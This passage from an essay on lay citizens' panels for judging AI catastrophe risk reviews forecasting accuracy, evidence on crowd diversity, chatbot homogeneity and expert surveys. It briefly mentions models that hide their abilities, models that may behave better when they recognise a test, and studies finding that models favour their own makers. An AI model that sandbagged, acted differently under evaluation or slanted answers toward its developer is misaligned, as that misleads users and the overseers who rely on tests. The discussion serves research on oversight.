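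The public's median forecast was closer to the outcome than the superforecasters' on 22% of the questions. In a relay search, a lay group could therefore improve the forecast on about a fifth of the questions, but the panel would have to know which ones. If it replaced the superforecasters' forecast with the public's every time the two differed, it would usually make the forecast worse.

An earlier tournament measures the capability condition more directly. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores them on the 38 questions that had resolved. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. The individual experts and superforecasters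 did not beat a rule that always predicted no change, and there was only weak evidence that their combined forecasts did.

The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. On AI, however, participants expected too little change. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Assuming no change is a good policy for a lay panel on many subjects, but not on AI capabilities. A panel also can't rely on the best short-term forecasters to judge extinction risk, because accuracy on the resolved questions had no correlation with people's views of long-term risk.

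Panels may soon start from machine forecasts. In 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second only to the superforecasters on ForecastBench, ahead of every language model tested. By October 2025 it had dropped to 22nd, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems had likely matched the superforecasters by the summer of 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) objects that the superforecasters answered only one set of questions, in mid-2024 and under severe time constraints, and that the machines have since faced different ones. This objection applies much more to the comparison with superforecasters than to the comparison with the public. A lay member who starts from a good machine forecast has less room to improve it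 and more room to make it worse.

### What people learn at work

All of these tests reward general knowledge and skill with numbers. They could miss what people know from using AI, or from working in the kind of organisation that would have to control it. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that 38% of employed adults use chatbots for tasks at work. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) describes a test of how well staff outside IT use AI to do their jobs, make decisions and deal with problems. The researchers also asked some participants whether they had ever disagreed with an AI system, and for examples. A panel on AI could usefully start by asking its members the same question.

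Suppose a company proposes that a human employee will approve every important action its AI agents take. One panel member works for an insurer, where she approves 200 chatbot-drafted letters a day. She knows that after the first week hardly anyone reads the letters before approving them. She suggests that the company plant errors in the queue and publish how many the staff catch. This improves the safeguard, and panel members without technical training can see why. On this point she meets the capability condition, and an AI researcher who has never done clerical work might not have thought of her suggestion.

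Her experience could also mislead her. If the chatbot at work keeps getting policy numbers wrong, she may conclude that AI is too stupid to be dangerous and argue for dropping a test for models that hide their abilities. The same knowledge that makes her capable on one safeguard can make her harmful on another. Experience with one tool in one office is a much better guide to how staff and managers behave than to what next year's systems will be able to do.

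Lay people's views about which institutions fail are harder to count as knowledge, because party loyalty influences them. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, early in a Republican presidency, in which 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI. A benefits claimant or a retired inspector may know exactly how a particular agency misses cases, but a general belief that "the government will never enforce this" may reflect little more than which party is in power.

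### Which parts of the problem lay people can improve

The condition is most plausible for the human side of a safeguard, such as whether staff will follow the procedure and how a worker could report a fault without losing their job. Many people have relevant experience, but even here the evidence is indirect. It shows that the experience is common but not that people use it well on a panel.

It fails for estimating the probability of extinction, where the answer depends so heavily on the form of the question that nobody could tell an improvement from a change of wording. It also fails for predicting how quickly AI will advance, because lay members would tend to move a panel's dates later, and the experts' dates have already tended to be too late. The same habit could affect how a panel judges routes to catastrophe. Lay members may well contribute a route that specialists have missed, but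 they may also reject a sound one because it happens too fast to seem real.

The condition is untested for technical safeguards, such as a method for detecting a model that hides what it can do. People are poor judges of how much they know, which is a reason to doubt that the condition holds, but a panel that defers to its advisers on such points might do no harm.

Researchers could measure i and d without waiting for a catastrophe. They could take inspection schemes from aviation, banking or medicine whose flaws later became public, remove the names, and give some lay people the original scheme and others the repaired one. They would then count how many people find the flaw in the original and how many break the repaired version. Giving AI specialists the same test would show whether the two groups miss the same flaws, which matters for a mixed panel at least as much as which group scores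 higher.

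## Experiments on whether a demographic mix makes groups think differently

Organisers balance a mini-public on traits that people can report on a form, such as age, sex, education and region. The diversity-beats-ability result requires members who search for answers differently and so get stuck at different ones, but forms don't record how people search. Balancing the traits meets this requirement only if people with different traits also think differently.

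### Why mixed crowds estimate only slightly better

In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds* (2018), the psychologists Stephanie de Oliveira and Richard Nisbett compared small crowds that were mixed on a social trait with small crowds whose members all shared it. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), participants completed nine judgment tasks, such as predicting the points scored in a rival football game, and the researchers averaged the answers of eight people at a time. Mixed crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin.

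De Oliveira and Nisbett explain this with three conditions that a mixed crowd must meet to do better. The demographic trait has to predict people's judgments, its effect has to be at least moderate, and the groups' average estimates have to fall on opposite sides of the truth. In seven surveys, people's judgments rarely met these conditions.

Suppose a panel estimates how many of 100 AI companies would fail a surprise security inspection, and the true answer is 40. Older members guess 36 on average and younger members 44. Within each age group, guesses have a standard deviation of 20. Eight younger people then have a typical error of about 8.1 points, and four of each have one of about 7.1. The mix cancels the two age groups' errors perfectly and still gains only a point, because most of the crowd's error comes from differences between individuals. If the two averages were 4 points apart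 instead of 8, the gain would be about 0.3. In general, compared with drawing everyone from one group or the other,

average reduction in squared error = (gap between the groups' averages ÷ 2)²

so halving the gap cuts the gain to a quarter.

A larger panel would benefit more from balancing age. With 150 members, individual differences mostly average out, and the typical error falls from 4.3 points for an all-younger panel to 1.6 for a mixed one. Results from crowds of eight may therefore understate what an assembly could gain.

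But the gain depends on the true answer. If it were 60, both age groups would guess too low, and a mixed panel would do worse than a younger one. Mixing can also hurt when the groups err in opposite directions. If the young were 2 points too high and the old 10 too low, their average would be 4 too low, which is worse than the young alone. The public's forecasts of AI progress have been much too slow, so most age groups probably err in the same direction on that question.

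### What happens in working teams

Members of a team can build on each other's ideas, so diversity might help a team more than it helps a crowd whose judgments are averaged. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, searching in 13 languages. The correlation with performance (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.014 for demographic diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.042 for job-related diversity, such as differences in role or length of service. All three were well below 0.1, the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a substantial correlation. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, a team with above-average demographic diversity has about a 50.4% chance of performing above average.

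These averages cover a wide range of effects. For demographic diversity, the researchers estimate that 80% of the underlying correlations lie between −0.18 and 0.21, so a mix helps some teams and harms others. On more complex tasks, the link was more positive for cognitive and job-related diversity but not for demographic diversity, which is discouraging for a panel on AI.

The figure for cognitive diversity is weak evidence about Hong and Page's mechanism, because most of those results are based on differences in educational level or type of degree, and two people with the same degree may approach a problem quite differently. Nearly half of the results also came from management teams, which are not much like a citizens' assembly.

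Mixed teams can also have drawbacks that offset their benefits. *It's about the process, not the product*, which combined 406 results from 38,304 teams, found that members of demographically diverse teams were more inclined to sort one another into "us" and "them".

A market experiment by Levine and colleagues found a much larger benefit. *Information elaboration and epistemic effects of diversity* describes how participants in South East Asia and North America traded in an artificial property market, in ethnically uniform or mixed groups. Everyone received all the information relevant to the prices. They sat together briefly before trading but couldn't see one another during it. *Hidden figures* reports that prices in the mixed markets fitted the true values 58% better. In the uniform markets, even skilled traders made pricing errors, and people were more willing to accept speculative prices.

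Since all the traders had the same information, differences in knowledge can't explain the result. One explanation is that people trust the judgment of others like themselves too readily. Fazelpour and Steel built a simulation in which demographic diversity helped by weakening conformity, even though the social groups in it had no special knowledge or skills. If that explanation is right, a demographic mix may make panel members more independent, which matters for the voting argument, but it wouldn't give them new heuristics.

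### Tests with marbles and fisheries

In *Swarm intelligence in humans* (2011), Krause, James and colleagues tested whether diversity can beat ability among members of the public. In one task, more than 2,000 visitors to a science museum guessed how many marbles were in a jar. The University of Bath's *Study finds that diversity can trump ability* reports that the average guess of random groups of more than 40 people was better than the best quarter of individual guesses. This result compares groups with individuals, whereas Hong and Page compare two groups. But Krause and colleagues also found that a group of strong individual performers could do worse than an equally large group of weak ones.

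A group of poor guessers can beat a group of good ones when the good guessers all err in the same direction. Suppose a jar holds 500 marbles. Three good guessers say 440, 450 and 460, and their average is 50 too low. Three poor guessers say 300, 570 and 630, which average exactly 500. Krause and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the type of problem, and they call diversity necessary but not sufficient. Their result is about the spread of guesses, so it doesn't show that varying the guessers' age or sex would produce that spread.

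In research on fisheries, which comes closer to judging a complex system, the groups did think differently. For *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of Stakeholders to Understand Social-Ecological Systems*, Aminpour Mohammadabadi (2020) asked 13 recreational fishers, 11 commercial fishers and 8 fisheries managers in Massachusetts to map what affects the striped bass population, drawing arrows from causes to effects. Recreational fishers concentrated on social influences, commercial fishers on biology and managers on management. Aminpour Mohammadabadi averaged the maps within each role and then took the median across the three roles.

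Eight scientists, who didn't know whose maps they were rating, judged the structure of the combined map 65% accurate, against 55% for the managers' map, 48% for the recreational fishers' and 43% for the commercial fishers'. They also rated the combined map best at predicting how the fishery would respond to changes such as warmer water or more poaching. The combined map had the advantage of drawing on all 32 people, but size can't be the whole explanation, because the managers were the smallest group and their map scored higher than those of the two groups of fishers. In a revised version of the study, published in 2021, simulated groups with more varied knowledge also did better.

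The study measured accuracy against scientists' opinions, so it could show that the fishers' collective view was close to the scientists', but not that the fishers had noticed something the scientists had missed. A similar test on AI safeguards would have the same limitation.

An earlier study of a German pike fishery separates role from demography better. Its 218 participants were anglers, angling-club managers and fisheries managers. The three groups had about the same average age and each was more than 94% men, but their combined map matched about 70% of the strong causal links in the scientists' map, compared with 53% to 63% for any one group's map.

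Aminpour, Gray and Jetter (2020), in *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, also found that averaging more people could make the result worse. The 135 anglers outnumbered everyone else, so knowledge that most people shared outweighed what the specialists knew. Averaging everyone at once scored 0.36 on a scale where 1 is best, while averaging within each role and then taking the median across roles scored 0.65. An assembly that mirrors the population and pools its estimates in one step would also give very little weight to what only a few members know.

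Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021), in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?*, measured the link between role and thinking directly. They interviewed 33 people involved with cod in the western Baltic, including fishers, tourism representatives and scientists, and calculated how much each pair of maps differed. In all five roles, people's maps differed more from outsiders' maps than from colleagues', but the difference was statistically significant in only three. In samples simulated from these maps, the mix of roles correlated with the variety of maps at 0.74, which they misread as a 74% probability that a socially diverse group is cognitively diverse. They didn't test whether the more varied groups performed better, and they acknowledge that a 2017 study by Stier and colleagues found no such link between background and people's maps of a marine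 food web.

### When a trait goes with a different experience

Demographic differences seem to help a group when they come with different experiences of the problem. Being a man or a woman gives little insight into a football score, but commercial fishers and fisheries managers see different parts of the same fishery.

Age can work this way too. *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025) used a survey in which 210 anglers and fishing guides in South Florida rated bonefish fishing from 1975 to 2015. The age groups described similar trends, but only people with more than 30 years' experience could rate the whole period. The youngest respondents' ratings differed from the full crowd's by 17.5% on average, against 2.9% for those aged 45 to 54. Random samples of 66 people came within 3.3%. The comparison favours mixed samples because it measures each sample against the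 full crowd's average, but a panel of under-35s couldn't remember the fishing of 1975.

### Level of worry and picture of the danger

Two panel members might both rate the danger from AI as 8 out of 10, one because criminals could steal a powerful model and the other because governments could come to depend on systems they can't switch off. Two others might both fear theft but rate the danger 3 and 8. Differences in ratings can make the panel's average more accurate if the ratings fall on either side of the truth, but only differences in how members think AI could cause harm can help the panel find a route to catastrophe that some of them have missed.

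Surveys mostly show that demographic traits predict how positive people are about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that younger, male and better educated people are generally more positive. Younger people are not always more positive, though. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of adults under 30 expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, against 42% of those aged 65 and over.

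Polls disagree about which age group worries more about AI's effect on jobs. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, CBS News (2026) found younger people relatively less likely to expect job losses. Pew Research Center (2026) found almost no difference in June, when 73% of under-30s and 71% of all adults expected fewer jobs. Americans' views on AI also differ little by party, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

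Almost none of this evidence concerns catastrophe. At the Harvard event on AI risk, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found no significant difference between the 25 people from academia and the 64 from outside it, though samples this small would probably have revealed only a large difference. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) found that 27% of 3,008 voters polled thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. A random panel of 150 would include about 40 such people, so random selection would produce a range of beliefs about the likelihood of extinction without quotas.

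Kennedy and colleagues got closer to how people picture AI risk by asking the 57% of adults who rated the risks as high to explain why. The most common reason, given by 27% of them, was that AI would erode human skills and relationships. Another 18% mentioned false information, 17% people's ability to control AI, and 11% criminal or other malicious uses. The 17% who mentioned control are about one in ten of all adults, and some of them meant slow regulation rather than a system that escapes its operators.

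An organiser would want to know whether young and old, or nurses and programmers, give different reasons. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association* (2026) points out that averages can't reveal subgroups who combine the same concerns in different ways. Kennedy and colleagues report large demographic gaps in exposure to AI. Of adults under 30, 62% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. Among people with postgraduate degrees, 46% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with no education beyond high school. But more exposure to the same chatbots may give people the same understanding of AI in more detail.

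The review of attitudes across sectors suggests that a person's relation to the technology is a better trait to look for, since drivers and pedestrians have different attitudes to self-driving cars. For AI, the comparable groups might be people who supervise an AI system at work, people whose benefit claim or job application a system has rejected, and people who maintain the power grid. Quotas for age and sex don't guarantee that any of these people are included. Of the usual quotas, region probably matters most, at least in a global assembly, since someone whose country buys all its AI from abroad has reason to think about a foreign company or government cutting off the supply.

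### Choosing members for how they reason

Organisers could use Aminpour and colleagues' method to select people who reason differently. Each candidate would draw a map of how AI could lead to catastrophe. Staff would then match up different words for the same idea, and a program would measure the distance between every pair of maps. A computer could easily compare the 79,800 pairs among 400 candidates, but interviewing each candidate for an hour would take one person ten weeks. A standard list of causes would save time, but Aminpour and colleagues think such lists hide real differences, and they attribute the contrary result on marine food webs to one.

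The method measures how much people's maps differ, but not whether those differences are useful. For example, someone who thinks phone masts will cause the catastrophe would have a very unusual map. Organisers would therefore need a second test of whether candidates can improve a flawed safeguard without making a sound one worse. They would also have to defend both tests against the charge that whoever writes them chooses the panel's conclusions.

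It may be easier to vary how members think once they are on the panel. In three experiments, *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* found that crowds combining intuitive and analytical judgments were more accurate than crowds using only one kind. In the third experiment, the combined crowds beat the purely analytical ones even though individual analytical judgments were more accurate than intuitive ones, apparently because the two kinds of judgment erred in different ways. An assembly could ask half its members for a quick first estimate and the other half to work through the reasons before answering. That would help little where intuition and analysis share an error, as they may when people judge exponential growth.

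Fairness is still a reason to balance demographics. Wallrich and colleagues note that the link between diversity and performance doesn't change the moral and legal case for equal opportunities. A long delay to AI might deprive an older patient of a treatment, and a catastrophe would take more years of life from a 20-year-old, so both have a claim to a say whether or not they reason differently. If organisers chose a panel only for its varied maps, it could be nearly all men, like the pike anglers, and women would have good grounds to reject its decisions.

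Organisers could combine the two aims by first setting the usual quotas, then recruiting several candidates for each seat and choosing within each quota the people whose maps add most to what the panel already covers. The quotas would rule out some combinations, but with enough candidates per seat the panel would probably lose little variety of thought.

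## Shared news, fiction and chatbots as sources of public thinking about AI

Organisers can fill a panel with people who reason differently only if the public still contains such people. If a million people learned about AI from the same few newspapers, films and chatbots, they may have only a few heuristics among them. However carefully organisers drew a panel from that million, its members would tend to get stuck in the same places.

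### When a million people count as ten

Suppose there are ten ways to picture how AI could lead to catastrophe. One starts with criminals stealing a model, another with staff who stop checking a model's work. In a varied public of a million, 100,000 people favour each picture. In a public of the same size with shared sources, 910,000 favour the picture common in those sources, and 10,000 favour each of the other nine. Ten people drawn at random from the varied public hold between six and seven of the pictures between them on average, while ten from the other public hold fewer than two.

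The effective number of pictures is the number of equally common ones that would be just as varied. If p is the share of people who favour a picture,

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

This gives 10 for the varied public and about 1.6 for the other. But the members of a random panel of 150 would still hold about eight of the ten pictures between them. So a large assembly searching for ideas can make up for much of the public's sameness, provided the one or two people with a rare picture speak up.

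Size helps much less with voting, because people who share sources tend to be wrong together. If ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, n voters count as only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have failed together on fewer than one. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as about 2.2 independent votes.

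If voters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the voters count as at most 1/ρ independent voters, however many there are. A million people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 count as ten. If each is right 55% of the time, an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) implies that the majority is right about 62% of the time, compared with 84% for 101 independent voters under the jury theorem.

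### News

News coverage of AI harms varies by country. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined 12,385 freely available articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa that reported harms from AI between January 2022 and October 2024. A language model sorted the harms into seven categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles and 25.1% of the Israeli ones, while misuse by malicious people appeared in 38.6% of the Australian articles and 31.1% of the American ones.

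The American articles also explained the dangers differently depending on the outlet's politics. On AI safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about systems that could escape human control. Both sides covered discrimination heavily, but for the left it meant mortgage software that turns down applicants of colour, and for the right it meant chatbots that favour leftists.

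Allaham and colleagues illustrate these contrasts with examples and don't count them, so they are limited evidence. But they suggest that a fragmented press leaves the public with more ways of reasoning than a single national newspaper would. Fragmentation also hinders a panel, because readers who have learned opposite ideas of what a biased system looks like will find it harder to agree on whether a new safeguard is an improvement.

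In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether dramatic stories about extinction crowd out concern about AI's present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms, which people thought more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read.

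So reading frightening headlines once adds a worry without displacing the others. But the experiments measured how worried people were, and someone can become more worried about extinction without learning any new way it could happen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result doesn't settle whether such stories influence institutions, for example in what they fund or regulate.

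Longer exposure can move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70% at the Harvard event, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation. People who already knew the subject moved less than newcomers did, but newcomers are the majority in any random panel, and a single persuasive speaker could push most of them the same way. If the speaker is mistaken, the newcomers' errors become correlated.

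### Films and stories

Fiction reaches people who never read about AI policy. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In another survey, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018) describes interviews with 22 people who had attended a match of the board game Go between humans and a machine. When asked about the term "AI", most talked about science-fiction films.

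All of this predates ChatGPT. In Pew's 2026 survey, far more people thought first of chatbots than of robots or science fiction, so films probably shape the public's first thoughts about AI less than they once did.

Specialists also complain that popular culture recycles a few plots. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* named the Pinocchio story, citing the android Data from *Star Trek*. Another said superintelligence makes for vivid stories, but being easy to talk about doesn't make it the greatest risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films like *The Matrix* give people a reference point for losing control of AI, but make the danger look like a superhero plot.

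People who have seen the same film may reason differently about AI. One viewer of *The Terminator* may conclude that nobody should let software launch missiles, and another that people fear AI because of films like it. The surveys record which films people have seen or mention first, but not what they concluded from them, so they are weak evidence that fiction narrows people's reasoning.

However, an experiment on healthcare AI suggests that stories can broaden the range of harms people think of. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the control group, damage to health, loss of services and breaches of privacy made up 79% of the answers. People who read stories spread their answers more widely, and those who also discussed the stories spread theirs most widely. Some harms, such as political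 and civic ones, came up only in the group that discussed the stories.

The study's entropy figures convert to an effective number of harm types of about 5 in the control group, 7.6 with stories and 13 with stories and discussion. Part of the last increase may come from spending longer on the question. Still, the figures measure the ideas people came up with, which are closer to Hong and Page's heuristics than ratings of worry are. Stories written to explore many possible harms seem able to widen the range of ideas in a group. A public that has watched the same few blockbusters may not get that benefit.

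### How alike chatbots' answers are

Many newsrooms and studios produce news and films, but a handful of companies make the popular chatbots. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models. To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar meanings. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, where 1 means identical. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

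Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same request will score as similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and format. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, which they treat as the original paper's main threshold for convergence. The original paper's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Without human answers to the same requests, nobody can say how unusual that similarity is.

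Their own sample of 750 time metaphors from 15 models was still very concentrated. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and among answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. The models' answers also included rarer comparisons, and asking for variety produced more of it.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with human writers on public debates, which are closer to what a panel on AI would discuss. It uses 1,039 short essays by people whom *The New York Times* had invited to 195 debates, and five models' answers to the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models, each represented by one typical argument. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed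 with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without the anxiety, while the human writers also brought up religious purification and how cultures misunderstand each other's habits.

The gap probably overstates how much chatbots and the public differ, because newspaper editors invite contributors who will disagree. A random group of citizens might repeat one another much more than those contributors do.

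Models from different developers also tend to make the same mistakes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, the errors of 21 AI judges had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Together, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Someone who checks one chatbot's answer against another's is therefore getting a second opinion that isn't very independent.

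### What chatbots do to their users' writing and opinions

Similar answers from chatbots matter for a panel only if users adopt them. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. The participants decided how much to use the chatbot, so people with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. But Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Human revisions changed the essays slightly and in many directions, while the models changed them a lot and in the same direction, even when told to make minimal edits.

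*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes Sourati and colleagues' analysis of 880,000 texts, in which language models made the style more uniform but left the core content the same. A more uniform style would do little harm to a search for ideas. The same review reports experiments in which people who used a chatbot's ideas wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. In others, users of a model felt more productive while the group's ideas converged. The evidence that ideas converge is therefore stronger when people ask a chatbot for ideas than when they ask it to polish their own writing.

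*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared how conversations with chatbots and Fishkin's Deliberative Polls affect people's opinions. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots from different companies. A quarter of them, the control group, talked about travel. The others discussed one of 12 topics from earlier polls, which covered 65 policy proposals in total. Six of the topics were about chatbots, such as how human they should seem, and none was about catastrophe.

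About 44% of those who discussed a policy topic with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the Deliberative Polls, where people learned from balanced materials and competing experts. There was no such link in the control group. This is some reason to think that the chatbots informed people and didn't merely sway them, although people can reach the same opinion for different reasons.

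After ten-minute conversations with a chatbot, the spread of opinion grew by about 0.1 on a ten-point scale, which was not clearly more than in the control group. In the polls, it fell by 0.13. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also narrowed in the polls but not after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than people with opposing views to tell users what they want to hear.

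If everyone's opinion moves the same way, the spread of opinions can stay steady despite a shared error. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the six models in how they shifted opinion, even though users rated them very differently for accuracy and enjoyment. For a voting public, six chatbots that push opinion the same way are much like the single opinion leader in Karge's model.

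Chatbots can also widen what people consider. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for essays that differed as much as possible, 40% to 52% of the main arguments had no counterpart among the newspaper's writers. A panel member who asks for ten different objections to a safeguard may well get one that nobody in the room would have raised. But each model still missed about half of the human arguments, and all five together missed about a third of those that only one person had made, which are the arguments a panel stuck on a problem most needs.

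How people use chatbots matters as much as the technology. Someone who asks a chatbot one question about AI risk and accepts the first answer gets the common argument. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a theoretical model of writing style in which people who share one assistant can drift towards a single norm, while people with personalised assistants can end up with different ones. The same may be true of arguments, though the model doesn't cover them. Pew found that half of American adults don't use chatbots, which limits the direct effect on public thinking for now.

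### Learning about AI from the companies that build it

A person who wants to know whether AI is dangerous may ask a chatbot, whose maker has an interest in the answer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, measured one form of bias towards a chatbot's maker. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models scored how favourable the answers were. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own makers than to rivals, but those from Google, Meta and Alibaba were not.

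On a scale where 1 would mean complete loyalty to the maker and complete hostility to every other company, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. No user would notice an average bias this small in a single conversation. Each company's newest model was its least biased, which may be progress or may mean that newer models are better at recognising when they are being tested.

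Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found a cruder bias in eight models. When asked to match words with names, the models paired pleasant words with their own name, company and chief executive. The preference followed the identity the researchers assigned, so GPT-4o favoured Gemini when told it was Gemini. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models also recommend AI more readily than comparable alternatives and overestimate salaries in AI jobs.

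These studies measured what models write about companies, products and careers. They did not measure what users come to believe about catastrophe, and it is unclear whether any bias would make users more or less worried about it. A company might gain if people thought its product was safe. But critics whom Hoes and Gilardi cite argue that talk of extinction benefits technology companies because it draws attention away from the harms their products cause today.

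*DeliberationBench* comes closest to measuring the effect on users, since half its topics were about chatbots. Its results were similar across six companies, which counts against a strong bias towards any one of them but can't rule out a bias that all AI companies share. The Deliberative Polls provide an outside check for a shared bias, but the poll on chatbots came from a forum that Meta held with Fishkin's laboratory, so an AI company had a part in that check too.

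Avoiding chatbots doesn't entirely avoid the problem, because AI wrote at least part of an estimated 9% of online news articles, according to a figure cited by Finke and Casper. Researchers could test the effect on reasoning by having some people learn about AI risk from a chatbot and others from a briefing by independent specialists, then asking everyone to list ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Comparing the effective number of routes in the two groups would show whether chatbots reduce the variety of answers, and comparing the lists would show which dangers the chatbot users had missed.

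## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Lay people have most to add to a panel if the experts on AI catastrophe all think alike. In Hong and Page's theorem they do, because the top group consists of copies of one solver. Real experts on AI disagree, often loudly, but they may still reason alike, since people who use the same method can reach very different estimates if they start from different figures. Different methods can also produce the same estimate. Surveys mostly record final estimates rather than the reasoning behind them.

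### Who counts as an expert

Since track records can't identify the experts on AI catastrophe, researchers have to choose some other mark of expertise. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used publication in six leading AI journals and conferences. In October 2023 they wrote to about 18,500 people who met this criterion, and 2,778 replied. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, was 5%.

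Experts chosen by other criteria give different estimates. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave 3% for extinction caused by AI, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

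| Group | Year | Median | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | 3% | AI causes extinction by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment |
| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 |

Some of this range comes from differing definitions, since humans could lose control of their future without dying out. But the tournament's two groups answered the same question, and their estimates still differed eightfold.

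Each way of choosing experts also filters out certain views. A reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that people who think powerful AI is far off rarely become AI safety leaders, and that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't attend a summit for safety leaders. The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* had a similar outlook to the safety leaders. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction above 10%.

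National security is a different profession, but its members may have heard the same arguments. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 officials, military officers and technical specialists for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Over half put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they find acceptable, according to the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. Since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, their worry isn't fully independent evidence.

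Drawing a panel's experts from only one of these groups therefore largely determines what they will say, so an organiser who wants varied views has to recruit from several.

### How far apart experts are

Answers vary widely even within one group. The AI researchers' median was 5%, but their mean was 16%, and the middle half of their answers spanned 19 percentage points. Some of that spread is probably noise. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about extinction through human inability to control AI, the median was 10%, twice as high, even though this is only one way AI could cause extinction and so can't be more likely than all of them together.

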